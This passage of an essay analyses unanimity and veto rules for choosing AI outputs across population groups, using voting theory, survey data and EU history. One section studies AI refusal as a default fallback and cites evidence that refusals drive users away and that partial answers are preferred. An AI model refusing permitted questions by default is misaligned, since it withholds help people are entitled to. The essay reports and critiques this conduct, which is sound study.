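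Individuals rather than groups held the vetoes, and the whole dataset averaged about 17 people per prompt. If 17 people each independently accept a random response 90 per cent of the time, there is a 52 per cent chance that a menu of four responses includes one they all accept, which is close to the observed figure. With 100 such people, the chance falls to about one in 9,400. Real tastes overlap, so the true decline would be gentler, but adding people can only add objections. A randomly drawn panel of 17 also has a 42 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population.

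Dong and colleagues left out prompts on which nobody flagged anything. That lowers the figure, because all four responses to such a prompt would have counted as unanimously accepted. The full dataset has 1,078 prompts. If nobody had objected to anything on the missing 759, the share with a unanimously accepted response would be 87 per cent. But participants made 4,901 entries in the flagging step, which would then average about 15 for each remaining prompt, or nearly one per person. Some prompts therefore probably dropped out for other reasons, so the share for the whole dataset is uncertain.

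Dong and colleagues counted every unflagged response as approved, which raises the figure. Flagging was optional, and participants made an entry in only 27 per cent of the 18,384 assessments. The rest could reflect consent, haste or indecision. The instructions also reserved the flag for safety violations and very poor quality, so a participant could strongly dislike a response and still leave it unflagged.

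Some of the flags look like mistakes. Of the 14 people who assessed responses to a prompt asking whether people should stop eating beef, nine flagged an answer that told people to stop, and four flagged one that defended beef as cultural heritage. One of the 14 flagged all four responses, explaining that "we all deserve good things". Those flags included a balanced summary that the other 13 had accepted, so the prompt was left without a unanimously accepted response. On a prompt about immigration, another participant flagged a response as unacceptable but also ranked it first. If 2 per cent of participants flag everything, 29 per cent of panels of 17 will include at least one of them.

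If the same people were sorted into a few groups, unanimous acceptance should be more common than 55 per cent, because a single erratic flag would probably have little effect on a reward model fitted to a whole group. A single well-founded objection would probably have little effect too. Unanimous acceptance should also be more common for everyday requests, since the prompts and responses were chosen to divide people. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for ordinary use with group vetoes.

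### Countries as voters

Dong and colleagues found unanimously accepted options in all 60 of their cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The voters were 137 countries. For each country, the researchers fitted one set of weights on 24 moral features to all its participants' choices, then used the weights to score 100 randomly generated policies.

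In half of the cases, a country approved the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies that it scored highest, so every country approved some policies, however bad they all were. In the other half, a country approved a policy that agreed with it on more than half of the dilemmas it had strong opinions about. A randomly generated policy has about an even chance of meeting that standard, because exactly one of a policy and its opposite meets it unless there is a tie.

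The countries' weights must be very similar, because lenient approval alone doesn't explain the result. If 137 countries each approved a random 20 per cent of the policies, the chance of a unanimous choice would be practically zero. A likely reason for the similarity is that each country's weights average the choices of many people who disagree with one another.

A second set of cases supports this explanation. Dong and colleagues built 60 elections in much the same way from a survey about who should receive a donated kidney, with 100 randomly generated recipients. The 301 voters were individuals, and no election had a recipient whom they all approved. In at least half of the elections, some recipient had the approval of about 96 per cent of the voters, so about a dozen people were enough to prevent unanimity. The two sets of elections also differ in topic, but the contrast suggests that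 unanimity among averaged groups is weak evidence of unanimity among their members.

### Drawing the groups

Redrawing the groups can change which answers pass even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the developer in the basic-income example merges Small with Middle, and the merged group's reward model gives each answer the average score of the group's members. Answer A, the flat endorsement, then scores 4.75 with the merged group, above the threshold of 4, so it passes. If the second rule chooses the answer with the highest population-weighted average, users now get A instead of B.

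Splitting a group has the opposite effect. Suppose a third of Large regards answer C, the balanced summary, as false balance and scores it 2, while the rest score it 8. Large's average is 6, so C passes. If the developer gives the dissatisfied third its own reward model and the same threshold, that third vetoes C. It makes up 20 per cent of the population, more than all of Small, but had no veto as part of Large. When scores are averaged and every group has the same threshold, splitting a group can never make a rejected output pass, because if the group's average is below the threshold, the average of at least one of its parts is too.

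Developers often define groups by demographics, and the choice of demographic matters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 language models in conversations on topics they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. A developer who gave vetoes only to political and ethnic groups would have missed the larger differences between age groups. Age might well matter less than politics on contested political questions, because these participants were judging whole conversations on any topic they liked.

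Demographic groups can also be poor predictors of individual judgement. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) studied how people labelled social media posts about US elections and measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). When people labelled posts as conspiracy theories, the association was 0.07 for political affiliation and 0.06 for ideology. The strongest association, between ideology and the label "speculation", was 0.27. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) suggests that individual preferences may explain more of the variation than demographic groups do in some datasets. In such cases, vetoes for demographic groups would leave most of the disagreement inside the groups, where the reward models average it away.

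*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) models a demographic group as a mixture of hidden subcommunities whose judgements can differ systematically. Under that assumption, more data about the group makes the estimate of its average judgement more accurate, but a developer would still have to identify the subcommunities to represent their separate views.

One way to identify the groups is to sort people by opinion. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 US participants for their views on 60 contested questions and had them vote on one another's statements. For each question, an algorithm grouped people with similar votes and chose the number of groups that gave the clearest separation. If each group held a veto, a clustering statistic would therefore determine the number of vetoes. On a question about gun control, the algorithm found six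 groups, one with about 61 per cent of the participants and another with about 5 per cent.

The same participants rated how well responses from eight language models represented their own perspective. A group counted as represented if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5. On average, one model's response represented about 39 per cent of the groups. Only 69 per cent of the groups were represented by at least one of the eight responses. The typical question had about six groups. If each had an independent 39 per cent chance of being represented, a single response would represent all six about once in 280 tries.

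Asking whether an answer represents a group's view is a much stricter test than asking whether the group finds it acceptable, and it can penalise balanced answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to include more viewpoints in each answer, points out that a one-sided answer often does better when the question is whether the whole response represents a particular user's view. Small might accept C without feeling that C represents it. So the wording of the question each group is asked could matter as much as the number of groups.

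Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that people with the same viewpoint don't always agree on whether a response represents it. They suggest this is one reason that, with groups weighted by size, most of the models scored below a baseline that represented only the largest group on each question. Sorting people by opinion therefore reduces hidden dissent but doesn't remove it.

### Writing better candidates

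So far the menu of candidates has been fixed or random, but a language model can also write candidates to address the groups' objections. The first table suggests how much this could help. With 20 groups, raising each group's acceptance rate from 80 to 90 per cent makes a single output about ten times as likely to satisfy every group, roughly the same gain as generating ten times as many candidates.

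Many objections are compatible, so one answer can meet several of them. Participants in CoVal wanted the answer on basic income to cite evidence from real trials, discuss work incentives and avoid implying that poorer people are lazy. One answer can do all three. Hitzig and colleagues tested such revised answers in a follow-up study with 982 participants. For each prompt, people compared the original favourite with one version rewritten to meet more of the crowd's criteria and another rewritten only for general helpfulness and clarity. The response that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60 per cent of the comparisons. The effect is real but modest, and it concerns which response people preferred, not whether anyone found it unacceptable.

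Better writing can't resolve a direct conflict over what the answer should do. Hitzig and colleagues describe some of the disagreements in CoVal as irreconcilable, including whether to take a stance or stay balanced and whether to refuse or engage. One prompt asked for a villain's dialogue containing an ethnic slur. Several participants flagged all four responses for containing the slur, while another thought none of them too inappropriate given the request. A version without the slur might satisfy the objectors, but it wouldn't fulfil the request. OpenAI acknowledges that for some of these disagreements, no single default will satisfy everyone.

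A model that writes candidates from people's stated opinions may also miss the objections that matter most to a veto. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariff policy. The summaries were less representative of participants who said they held a minority view than of other participants. According to the paper, the models were more likely to overlook minority opinions because these were scarce in the input. A developer could counter this by giving the model each group's objections separately, if the groups match the minorities in question.

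The number of candidates needed depends on the rule. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, study statements drawn from an endless supply, such as the output of a language model. They use a version of the proportional veto core, in which larger coalitions can block more statements, with a tolerance ε that makes blocking slightly harder. They prove that at least a share ε of the supply is always in this core, however much the voters disagree. With ε = 0.05, 59 samples therefore have at least a 95 per cent chance of including a statement in the core. The number of samples needed to identify such a statement is larger and grows roughly with 1/ε². The guarantee covers every possible coalition, so nobody has to define the groups in advance.

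In experiments with simulated voters, Chooi and colleagues found that a language model could also write good common-ground statements directly. But when the model was not properly tuned to the population, its statements were significantly worse than those their sampling method chose.

Under a unanimity rule, the share of possible outputs that every group accepts can be zero, and sampling can't distinguish zero from a very small share. Even if 259 candidates in a row fail, the share might still be one in a hundred.

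## What happens when no output passes?

When the groups veto every candidate, the system gives its fallback without checking whether anyone accepts it. Every deadlock therefore benefits the group that likes the fallback best. This advantage for the existing arrangement is called status-quo bias. A developer can't remove it, because the system has to do something when it receives a prompt, but the choice of fallback determines which group benefits.

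### Whom each fallback favours

A developer could fall back on a refusal, a neutral summary of views, the reference model's answer, the previous model version, or a question to the user about which answer they want. In the basic-income example, the refusal is R and the neutral summary is C. Suppose the reference model gives A or B with equal probability. Suppose also that the developer trained the previous version on one reward model for everybody, so it gives A 85 per cent of the time and B otherwise. If the system asks users, members of Large and Middle choose A and members of Small choose C.

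The table gives each group's average score over all replies, assuming that groups care about what the system tells everybody. The last column lists the answers that pass if each group accepts only answers it likes at least as much as the fallback.

| Fallback | Large | Middle | Small | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 | 4 | 4 | B, C and R |
| Neutral summary | 6 | 6 | 6 | C |
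| Reference model's answer | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3 | none |
| Asking the user | 9.4 | 6.85 | 1.75 | none |
| Previous model version | 9.85 | 6.85 | 1.6 | none |

The groups' preferences are the same in every row, but nothing passes when the fallback is the previous version. Large would rather keep a model that mostly gives A than accept B, and Small still vetoes A. Small then gets 1.6, less than it would get from a refusal, because it can veto A but can't stop the fallback from producing it. If each release falls back on the one before, an early advantage for Large can last through many releases.

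The neutral summary helps Small for a similar reason, since C is Small's favourite and Small loses nothing by vetoing B. Asking the user looks much better if groups care only about the answers their own members receive, because everyone then gets a favourite. But asking also lets a user request an answer that a group vetoed because it demeans that group. In bargaining theory, the scores in each row would be the disagreement point.

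### Is refusing neutral?

Every group scores lower with a refusal than with B: Large by 5 points, Middle by 2 and Small by 1. A refusal seems even-handed because it gives all three groups a 4. But CoVal's participants disagreed about whether to refuse at all, and when refusal is the fallback, a group that wants AI systems to stay out of politics gets its first choice whenever the others fail to agree.

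Refusals can also harm the people who asked. Language models respond with some randomness, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one later. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation as a natural experiment on the logs of 15 models, limited to prompts that a moderation tool gave some risk score. A refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that had enough data for a precise estimate. The other six showed no clear effect, and the one positive estimate among them seems to come from persistent users retrying the refused request. Whether someone sends another message is a rough measure of harm, since a user who leaves may find the answer elsewhere.

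People also dislike refusals when they judge them directly. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes between pairs of chatbot replies, in which refusals on ethical grounds cut the win rate from 36 to 8 per cent. However, in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people rate 3,840 exchanges and found that a partial answer, with general information but no actionable detail, more than halved negative reactions compared with a flat refusal. Participants preferred full compliance even when the scenario gave them a malicious purpose, so user satisfaction can't be used to decide when a system should refuse. Six reward models tested in the study undervalued partial answers, so a group's reward model might veto a partial answer that the group's members would prefer to a refusal.

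On this evidence, refusing to answer contested questions by default has significant drawbacks, mostly for the people who ask them. A short, general answer would often be a fallback with fewer drawbacks, if the developer can write one that doesn't take a side.

### The price of consent

The classic argument for tolerating deadlock comes from taxation. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament should vote on public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and that approval should require near-unanimous consent. He thought it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for an activity that doesn't serve their interests (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 2232*, 2017). *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains that unanimity would guarantee that everyone benefits in proportion to their tax. Wicksell later settled for three quarters or seven eighths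 of the votes because full unanimity would make agreement too difficult to reach, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut*.

Wicksell's argument relies on two conditions that AI outputs may not meet. The first is that taxes are divisible. If a bridge is worth more than it costs, some division of the bill leaves everyone better off, so an objection can be met by dividing the bill differently. An answer about polygyny involves no bill to divide. The second condition is a fair starting point. Wicksell held that consent produces just taxes only where the existing distribution of wealth is just. In an AI system the starting point is the fallback, and a veto does little for a group that the fallback already disadvantages.

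James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed Wicksell's compromise into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* covers external costs, the losses a person expects from other people's decisions. These costs fall as more people are required to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity because each person can then block any harmful decision. *The Costs of Decision-Making* adds the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grow with the number of people who must agree. If decision-making costs were the only costs, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule. The best rule minimises the sum of external and decision-making costs, and *The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that a rational person would always support unanimity if decision-making costs were negligible.

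That condition seems to favour vetoes by reward model, because a filter can check an output against ten thresholds almost instantly and without bargaining. But bargaining also helps people discover agreements. A parliament might spend weeks amending a bill until it passes, whereas the filter returns the fallback, so disagreement leads to blocked answers instead of long meetings. Automation does have the advantage that nobody can intimidate a reward model. Assemblies that sought unanimity sometimes got it by shouting down or threatening dissenters, according to the encyclopedia article *Majority Rule*.

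### Counting blocked answers as losses

The political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule would best suit people who don't yet know what they will want. Such people can lose by opposing a change that passes or by wanting one that fails, and Rae gave both losses the same weight. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority rule is uniquely best. The intuition is that if k of n voters want a change, passing it disappoints n − k people and blocking it disappoints k, so following the majority disappoints fewer.

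Suppose three groups are each equally likely to want or oppose a change, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a group loses only if both of the others disagree with it, which has probability 0.25. Under unanimity, a group never has a change imposed on it, but it loses whenever it wants a change and at least one other group objects, which has probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

| Rule | An unwanted change passes | A wanted change fails | Total |
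|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If an imposed change is c times as bad as a blocked one, the expected loss is 0.125c + 0.125 under majority rule and 0.375 under unanimity. Unanimity is therefore better only if c is greater than 2.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of groups grows. Suppose k of n groups favour a change, all have the same stakes, and imposing an unwanted change on a group is c times as bad as blocking one it wants. Passing the change then does less harm than blocking it when c × (n − k) is less than k, or when the share of groups in favour is above c / (1 + c). Unanimity is therefore the best rule only if one group's objection outweighs the wishes of all the others, which requires c to exceed n − 1. With ten groups, c would have to exceed 9. Wicksell's threshold of three quarters is right if c is 3,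 and seven eighths is right if c is 7. These thresholds don't depend on how likely each group is to want a change.

For an AI system, c is the harm to a group from giving an answer it rejects, divided by the harm from withholding one it wants. On basic income, Small is 3 points worse off with A than with the refusal, and 2 points worse off with the refusal than with C, so c is only 1.5. If all prompts were like this one, Small would do better under majority rule, provided it was as likely as any other group to be in the majority. A group that expects to lose most votes has a further reason to want a veto.

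The best candidates for a veto are outputs whose harm is hard to reverse and whose absence does little harm. Examples include an AI agent deleting records that several groups share, publishing a community's restricted ceremonial texts, or naming the members of a persecuted group. Many medical questions are worse candidates, since a refusal could leave someone without help, while an answer would only offend the objecting group. Opinion questions are harder to classify. One person who reads a one-sided answer about basic income can easily find another view, but the same answer given to millions of people might shift a public debate.

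### Adding veto holders

Rae models one change at a time, whereas George Tsebelis uses his theory of veto players to study how many possible changes could pass. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or collective body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo.

Suppose answers are scored from 0 to 10 by how much they support a basic income, the fallback answer scores 8, and each group accepts any answer at least as close to its ideal as the fallback is. A group with an ideal of 3 accepts everything from 0 to 8. A group with an ideal of 6 accepts 4 to 8, so both accept anything in that range. Adding a third group with an ideal of 5 doesn't change the shared range, because that group accepts 2 to 8. If the third group's ideal is 7.5 instead, the shared range shrinks to between 7 and 8. If its ideal is 9, it accepts only 8 and above,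 so the fallback is the only answer all three groups accept.

An extra veto can therefore only shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same. Tsebelis, in *Veto Players*, argues that policy becomes more stable as veto players become more numerous or further apart. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the standard view that countries with more veto players can make firmer commitments but adapt less well. Groups could rely on an AI system with many vetoes to keep its commitments, but it might also keep giving an outdated answer after the evidence had changed.

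### Vetoes in Poland and the EU

From the mid-17th to the late 18th century, any deputy in the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth could end the session and annul everything it had passed. This right, the liberum veto, was based on the principle that all nobles were equal. It was much more destructive than a veto over single outputs, because one objection cancelled a whole session's work. Many historians consider it a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline, especially in the 18th century, when foreign powers could bribe a single deputy to stop a reform. They disagree about how early such manipulation began. Some suspect that Władysław Siciński, usually credited with the first use in 1652, acted for the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł, but others see no evidence of it. The veto's effects are also hard to separate from those of a weak crown and powerful neighbours. The constitution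 of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto, four years before the Commonwealth ceased to exist.

The European Union provides better data. Its 27 governments must agree unanimously on most foreign policy, taxation and the admission of new members. *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that the political scientist Michal Ovádek has counted 48 vetoes, including 21 by Hungary and 7 by Poland. Such counts are probably too low because governments can also block a measure informally without leaving a public record, as Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out about an earlier tally.

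The EU's freeze on Russian assets shows how much the fallback matters. Governments used to have to agree unanimously to renew the freeze every six months, so any one of them could have ended it by refusing. In December 2025 they replaced the renewals with a long-term freeze, as IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* describes. A government that wants the assets released must now persuade others, because the fallback has changed from release to freeze.

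Governments can also use vetoes as bargaining leverage. Matthias Goldmann and Alberto Alemanno write in *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that Hungary under Viktor Orbán used its consent to obtain the release of frozen EU funds. They argue that the unanimity rule itself is at fault, since deadlocks continued after Orbán lost power and Germany has blocked sanctions on Israeli politicians. A filter that judges each output separately leaves less room for such deals, though a group could still cause deadlock by inflating its thresholds.

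Political scientists disagree about how far vetoes have paralysed the EU. In 1966, the six member governments adopted the Luxembourg Compromise to end a French boycott. France insisted that talks on very important national interests continue until everyone agreed. The six recorded that they disagreed about what to do if talks failed, and they set no fallback. Most scholars believe the compromise gave every government an informal veto and obstructed decisions for almost two decades, even where the treaty allowed majority votes.

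Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, question that account. They studied the effect of a 1974 summit at which governments renounced the practice, and found no significant effect. This could mean that the informal veto survived the summit. Golub and Ovádek think it more likely that the formal voting rules had worked all along, because the possibility of a vote encourages compromise even if nobody calls one. If so, the number of votes held is a poor guide to how much majority rule matters.

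Evidence on speed supports the same conclusion. Häge (2012) reports that earlier studies agreed that majority voting speeds up EU decisions. Golub (2007) considers the conclusions of four such studies unreliable, but his own analysis also found that majority voting sped up the most important types of legislation. Faster decisions aren't necessarily better. TSPMI's *The pros and cons of unanimity in EU's foreign policy* reports that Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, defended unanimity, arguing that it makes governments work for unity and commits them to the result. CER, a think tank, replies that governments usually reach consensus under majority voting too. A government in the minority has a reason to negotiate because it can't simply block the decision.

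### Ways out of a deadlock

One remedy is to try unanimity first and apply a second rule if nothing passes. In the first section's deadlock, Middle raises its threshold to 6.5. If the second rule picks the answer with the highest population-weighted average, A wins. Small's veto then has no effect, and Middle gains from the deadlock, because A gives it 7 and B would have given it 6. If the rule picks the answer whose lowest score is highest, C wins. Picking the answer with the fewest vetoes doesn't help, because each answer has one. The second rule is in effect the fallback, and the developer has to choose it with the same care.

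Supermajorities help most when there are many groups. With three groups, any threshold above two thirds still requires all three to accept. In the earlier example of ten independent groups that each accept 80 per cent of outputs, the share that passes rises from 11 per cent to 38 per cent if nine acceptances are enough, and to 68 per cent if eight are. However, the developer can then overrule one or two groups, and they may be the same ones each time.

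The required majority can also depend on what is at stake, as Nikolaos Tzifakis proposes in BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* for talks with countries that want to join the EU. Sensitive decisions would need 72 per cent of governments, representing 65 per cent of the population, and a government that stated vital reasons could still refer the matter to national leaders, who decide by consensus. For technical checks, a recommendation from the European Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority rejected it within 90 days. An AI developer could similarly reserve vetoes for irreversible actions and let its own draft stand on routine questions unless most groups object. This would end many deadlocks, but it would give the developer the advantage that the fallback has now.

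Another option is to require any group that vetoes an answer to name one it would accept. This stops indiscriminate vetoes, such as those of the CoVal participant who flagged all four responses about eating beef, but groups can still sincerely disagree. Middle, with its higher threshold, can name A while Small names B, and nothing passes. A cap on the number of vetoes is more reliable. If three groups may each veto at most five of 16 candidates, they can remove no more than 15, so at least one survives. With ten groups, the cap falls to one veto each, which gives little protection if the candidates include several versions of the same offensive answer. The proportional veto core applies a similar limit to coalitions.

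Vetoes could also expire. Expiry makes little sense for a single reply, which a user expects within seconds, but it could suit a standing ban on a topic. A group would have to renew its ban every year, say, or it would lapse. If the group could renew without limit, only forgotten vetoes would expire, but with a limit, the other groups could wait for the ban to end. Expiry also requires a decision about what happens afterwards, and the history of the asset freeze suggests that this matters more than the length of the term.

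Stakeholders can agree on a remedy more easily before a deadlock than during one. *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks* (Kiorri, 2026) reports that EU treaties contain clauses that would let governments switch from unanimity to majority voting, but that activating them requires unanimity and governments have never used them since their introduction in 2009. Eleven governments called for an examination of such clauses in September 2026, but Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* described any change as unlikely in the short term. An AI developer can usually rewrite its rules alone. This makes deadlocks easier to fix, but it also lets the developer remove a group's veto unless a contract or a law protects it.

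## Does a veto protect minorities?

A veto protects a small group from answers that harm it. But a veto can only block answers, so the group can't use it to get an answer it needs if another group rejects that answer.

In the running example, Small makes up 15 per cent of the population, and its veto stops the system from giving answer A, the flat endorsement of a basic income. Now suppose members of Small ask how to keep a religious fast safely while taking insulin. Answer D gives practical advice. Small scores it 9 and Middle scores it 5, but Large thinks the advice is too risky and scores it 3, below its threshold of 4. Large vetoes D, so the people who asked get a refusal, and Small's own veto does not help them.

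Large could have blocked D without a unanimity rule, because it makes up 60 per cent of the population and wins any majority vote. The rule adds vetoes for Middle and Small. Suppose that Large and Small accept D but Middle objects. D would pass a majority vote with the support of three quarters of the population, but under the unanimity rule Small goes without it. The rule lets a small group block outputs that all the others accept, but the group also needs their consent for the outputs it wants. The rule therefore suits a group that mostly wants to avoid certain outputs better than one that mostly wants outputs others dislike.

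### Does blocking use up a group's share?

A group can avoid everything it opposes and still get nothing it wants. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 voters choose ten items from 27. A majority of 60 approves 17 items. The other 40 voters oppose seven of those and approve only the ten items that the majority doesn't care about. A rule that ranks items by approvals minus disapprovals picks the ten majority items that nobody opposes. The 40 voters get none of the items they approve, although their proportional share would be four.

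Whether this result is fair depends on how much a successful objection is worth. If blocking a disliked item counts as much as electing a liked one, the 40 voters have already used some of their influence and may deserve fewer than four items. If the right to block is separate from the right to representation, they still deserve four. Kraiczy and colleagues design voting rules for both views. Under the second view, supporters buy items from a limited budget, and opponents raise the price. Over many prompts, a rule of this kind would let Small get some answers like D by spending more of its budget on them.

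Anthropic faced a similar choice when it asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on proposed principles for a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the final list included the principles that a majority supported and left out minority views. A veto would have let a minority remove principles from that list, but not add any.

Vetoes make more sense for some decisions than for others. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) compares a buffet with binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. Guests at a buffet need some dishes they like and can ignore the rest. Nobody in the department can ignore the guidelines, so it may matter more that no group strongly objects to many of them. An AI system that lets each user choose among several kinds of answer is closer to the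 buffet, so a veto over D would be hard to justify there. A single answer for everyone, or a statement the system writes on behalf of a whole group, is closer to the guidelines.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

The unanimity rule gives a group of 1 per cent as much power as a group of 60 per cent. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a veto that grows with the size of the group, so that x per cent of the voters can block about x per cent of the options. Suppose there are n voters and a coalition T contains |T| of them. T blocks an option a if there is a set of options that everyone in T prefers to a, and that set makes up a share of the menu larger than

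1 − |T|/n.

The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks.

Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, describe a society of 100 people choosing among a, b and c. Sixty people rank a first, b second and c last, and forty rank b first, c second and a last. A majority vote chooses a. The core excludes a because the forty prefer both b and c to it, and those are two thirds of the options, more than the required 60 per cent. It also excludes c because everyone prefers b to c, so only b remains. Ianovski and Kondratev think the better choice between a and b depends on the decision. A president whom 60 per cent of the public opposes would achieve little, which favours a. But if the options are terms for ending an armed conflict, a is unlikely to stop the violence.

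The table applies Moulin's rule to the four answers about basic income, each of which counts as a quarter of the menu. Groups have votes in proportion to their population in the third column and one vote each in the fourth.

| Answer | Strongest objection | Votes by population | One vote per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small prefers B, C and R (75% of the menu) | stays, because Small needs more than 85% | Small blocks it, because it needs only 67% |
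| B | Large and Middle prefer A (25%) | they block it, because they need only 15% | stays, because they need more than 33% |
| C | Large prefers A and B (50%) | Large blocks it, because it needs only 40% | stays, because Large needs more than 67% |
| R | everyone prefers B and C (50%) | everyone blocks it | everyone blocks it |

With votes allocated by population, the core contains only A, which is also the only answer that the unanimity rule excludes. Small would need more than 25 per cent of the votes to block A. With one vote per group, the core contains B and C. C is in the core only because Middle scores it the same as B. If Middle scored B slightly higher, Large and Middle would both prefer A and B to C, and together they would block C.

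One vote per group also makes the result depend on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer splits Large into three groups with the same preferences, Small has 20 per cent of the five votes, and A returns to the core. Weighting votes by population avoids this problem, since the three parts of Large have the same total weight as the whole.

A group can block its least favourite option only if its share of the votes is larger than that option's share of the menu. Small could block A if the menu contained seven distinct answers, because A would be about 14 per cent of the menu. On a menu of 16, Small could block its two least favourite answers. If three of the 16 were versions of A, Small could block the two it liked least but not the third.

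The members of a coalition must also agree on which options are better. If half of Small preferred A to a refusal, all of Small would still prefer B and C to A, but those are only half the menu. A group whose members object to the same option but disagree about the alternatives gets much less protection from the core than from a unanimity rule.

### Why the veto can't be stronger

Moulin proved that the core of a finite menu always contains at least one option, and that no stronger veto based only on a coalition's size can guarantee this. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size and ten options, and each group ranks a different option last. To block an option, a single group must prefer more than 90 per cent of the menu to it. Each group prefers exactly 90 per cent of the menu to its last choice, so every option stays in the core. If exactly 90 per cent were enough, the groups would block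 all ten options.

A unanimity rule goes far beyond this limit because it lets each group veto every option, so it will sometimes select nothing, however the developer sets it up. To always get an answer, the developer has to give up some of the protection, and the smallest groups lose the most.

An older procedure also guarantees an answer by limiting each voter to one veto. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed that each voter suggest one option, that the status quo join the list, and that each voter in turn strike the option they like least. There is one more option than voters, so exactly one remains. The same is true of the running example if each group counts as one voter. The order of the vetoes can decide the result. If Small strikes first, then Middle, then Large, they remove A, R and C, and B wins. If Large instead goes before Middle, Large removes R, and Middle has to choose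 between B and C, which it likes equally, so C could win.

Ianovski and Kondratev remove the effect of order by letting all voters strike options at once. Each option starts with the same capacity, and all voters reduce the capacity of their least favourite remaining option at the same speed until one option is left. They also found a fast way to calculate the whole core. The obvious method checks every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each extra voter.

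The core can be large, leaving much of the choice to a second rule. In Ianovski and Kondratev's simulations with ten voters and random rankings, the core contained an average of 71 per cent of the options when there were ten options, but only 36 per cent when there were eleven, because each voter was then a large enough share of the electorate to block one option alone. With many voters and few options, the core contains about half the options on average.

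### Extending the core to endless possible answers

Moulin's rule counts the options on a menu, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure options by how often the model writes them. In their version, a coalition T blocks a statement a if everyone in T prefers to a a set of statements whose total probability is larger than

1 − |T|/n + ε.

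The tolerance ε makes blocking harder. Some tolerance is necessary, because without it the core can be empty when the model can write infinitely many statements. For example, if everyone prefers each statement to the one before, everyone together blocks every statement. A minority must also be larger than ε to have a veto, so with ε = 0.05, a group of 5 per cent or less can't block anything.

Their algorithm is simple:

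1. Ask the model for a large number of statements.
2. Pick a voter at random and remove the remaining statement that this voter likes least.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

A group with 15 per cent of the population makes about 15 per cent of the removals, so its veto power is proportional to its size. The winner is in the core of the sampled voters and statements because each voter removed something they liked less than the winner. For example, a coalition with 30 per cent of the sampled voters removes about 30 per cent of the statements, and each member likes the winner more than what they removed. The whole coalition can therefore prefer at most about 70 per cent of the statements to the winner, and it would have to prefer more than that to block the winner.

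The sample must also represent the full population and everything the model might write. Chooi and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of statements and removals grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the population. Their formula gives about 48,000 statements for a 95 per cent chance of success at ε = 0.05. Reducing ε to 0.01, which gives some protection to groups just above 1 per cent, raises this to about 1.5 million.

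No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For example, half the voters might prefer one statement and half another, while the model writes one of them slightly more often. The more frequent statement is the right choice, but identifying it is like finding out which way a slightly biased coin leans, which takes a number of tosses that grows with 1/ε². This worst case may matter little in practice, because the other statement could be nearly as good.

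People can't search 48,000 statements for the one they like least, though reward models could score that many. Chooi and colleagues also show that voters need to compare only two statements at a time. With 20 statements, the algorithm needs 190 comparisons in total.

### The model's habits as a source of power

Because the veto rule weights texts by probability instead of counting them, how much a group can block depends on how likely the model is to write each text. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority 1 per cent of the time. A minority slightly larger than 1 per cent plus the tolerance can block the insult, even if a narrow majority prefers it. The Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head majority contests, would choose the insult in that case.

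The same feature can also work against a minority. Small prefers every other answer to A. When votes are proportional to population and the tolerance is almost zero, Small can block A if the model writes A less than 15 per cent of the time. If the model writes A half the time, Small would need half the votes to block it.

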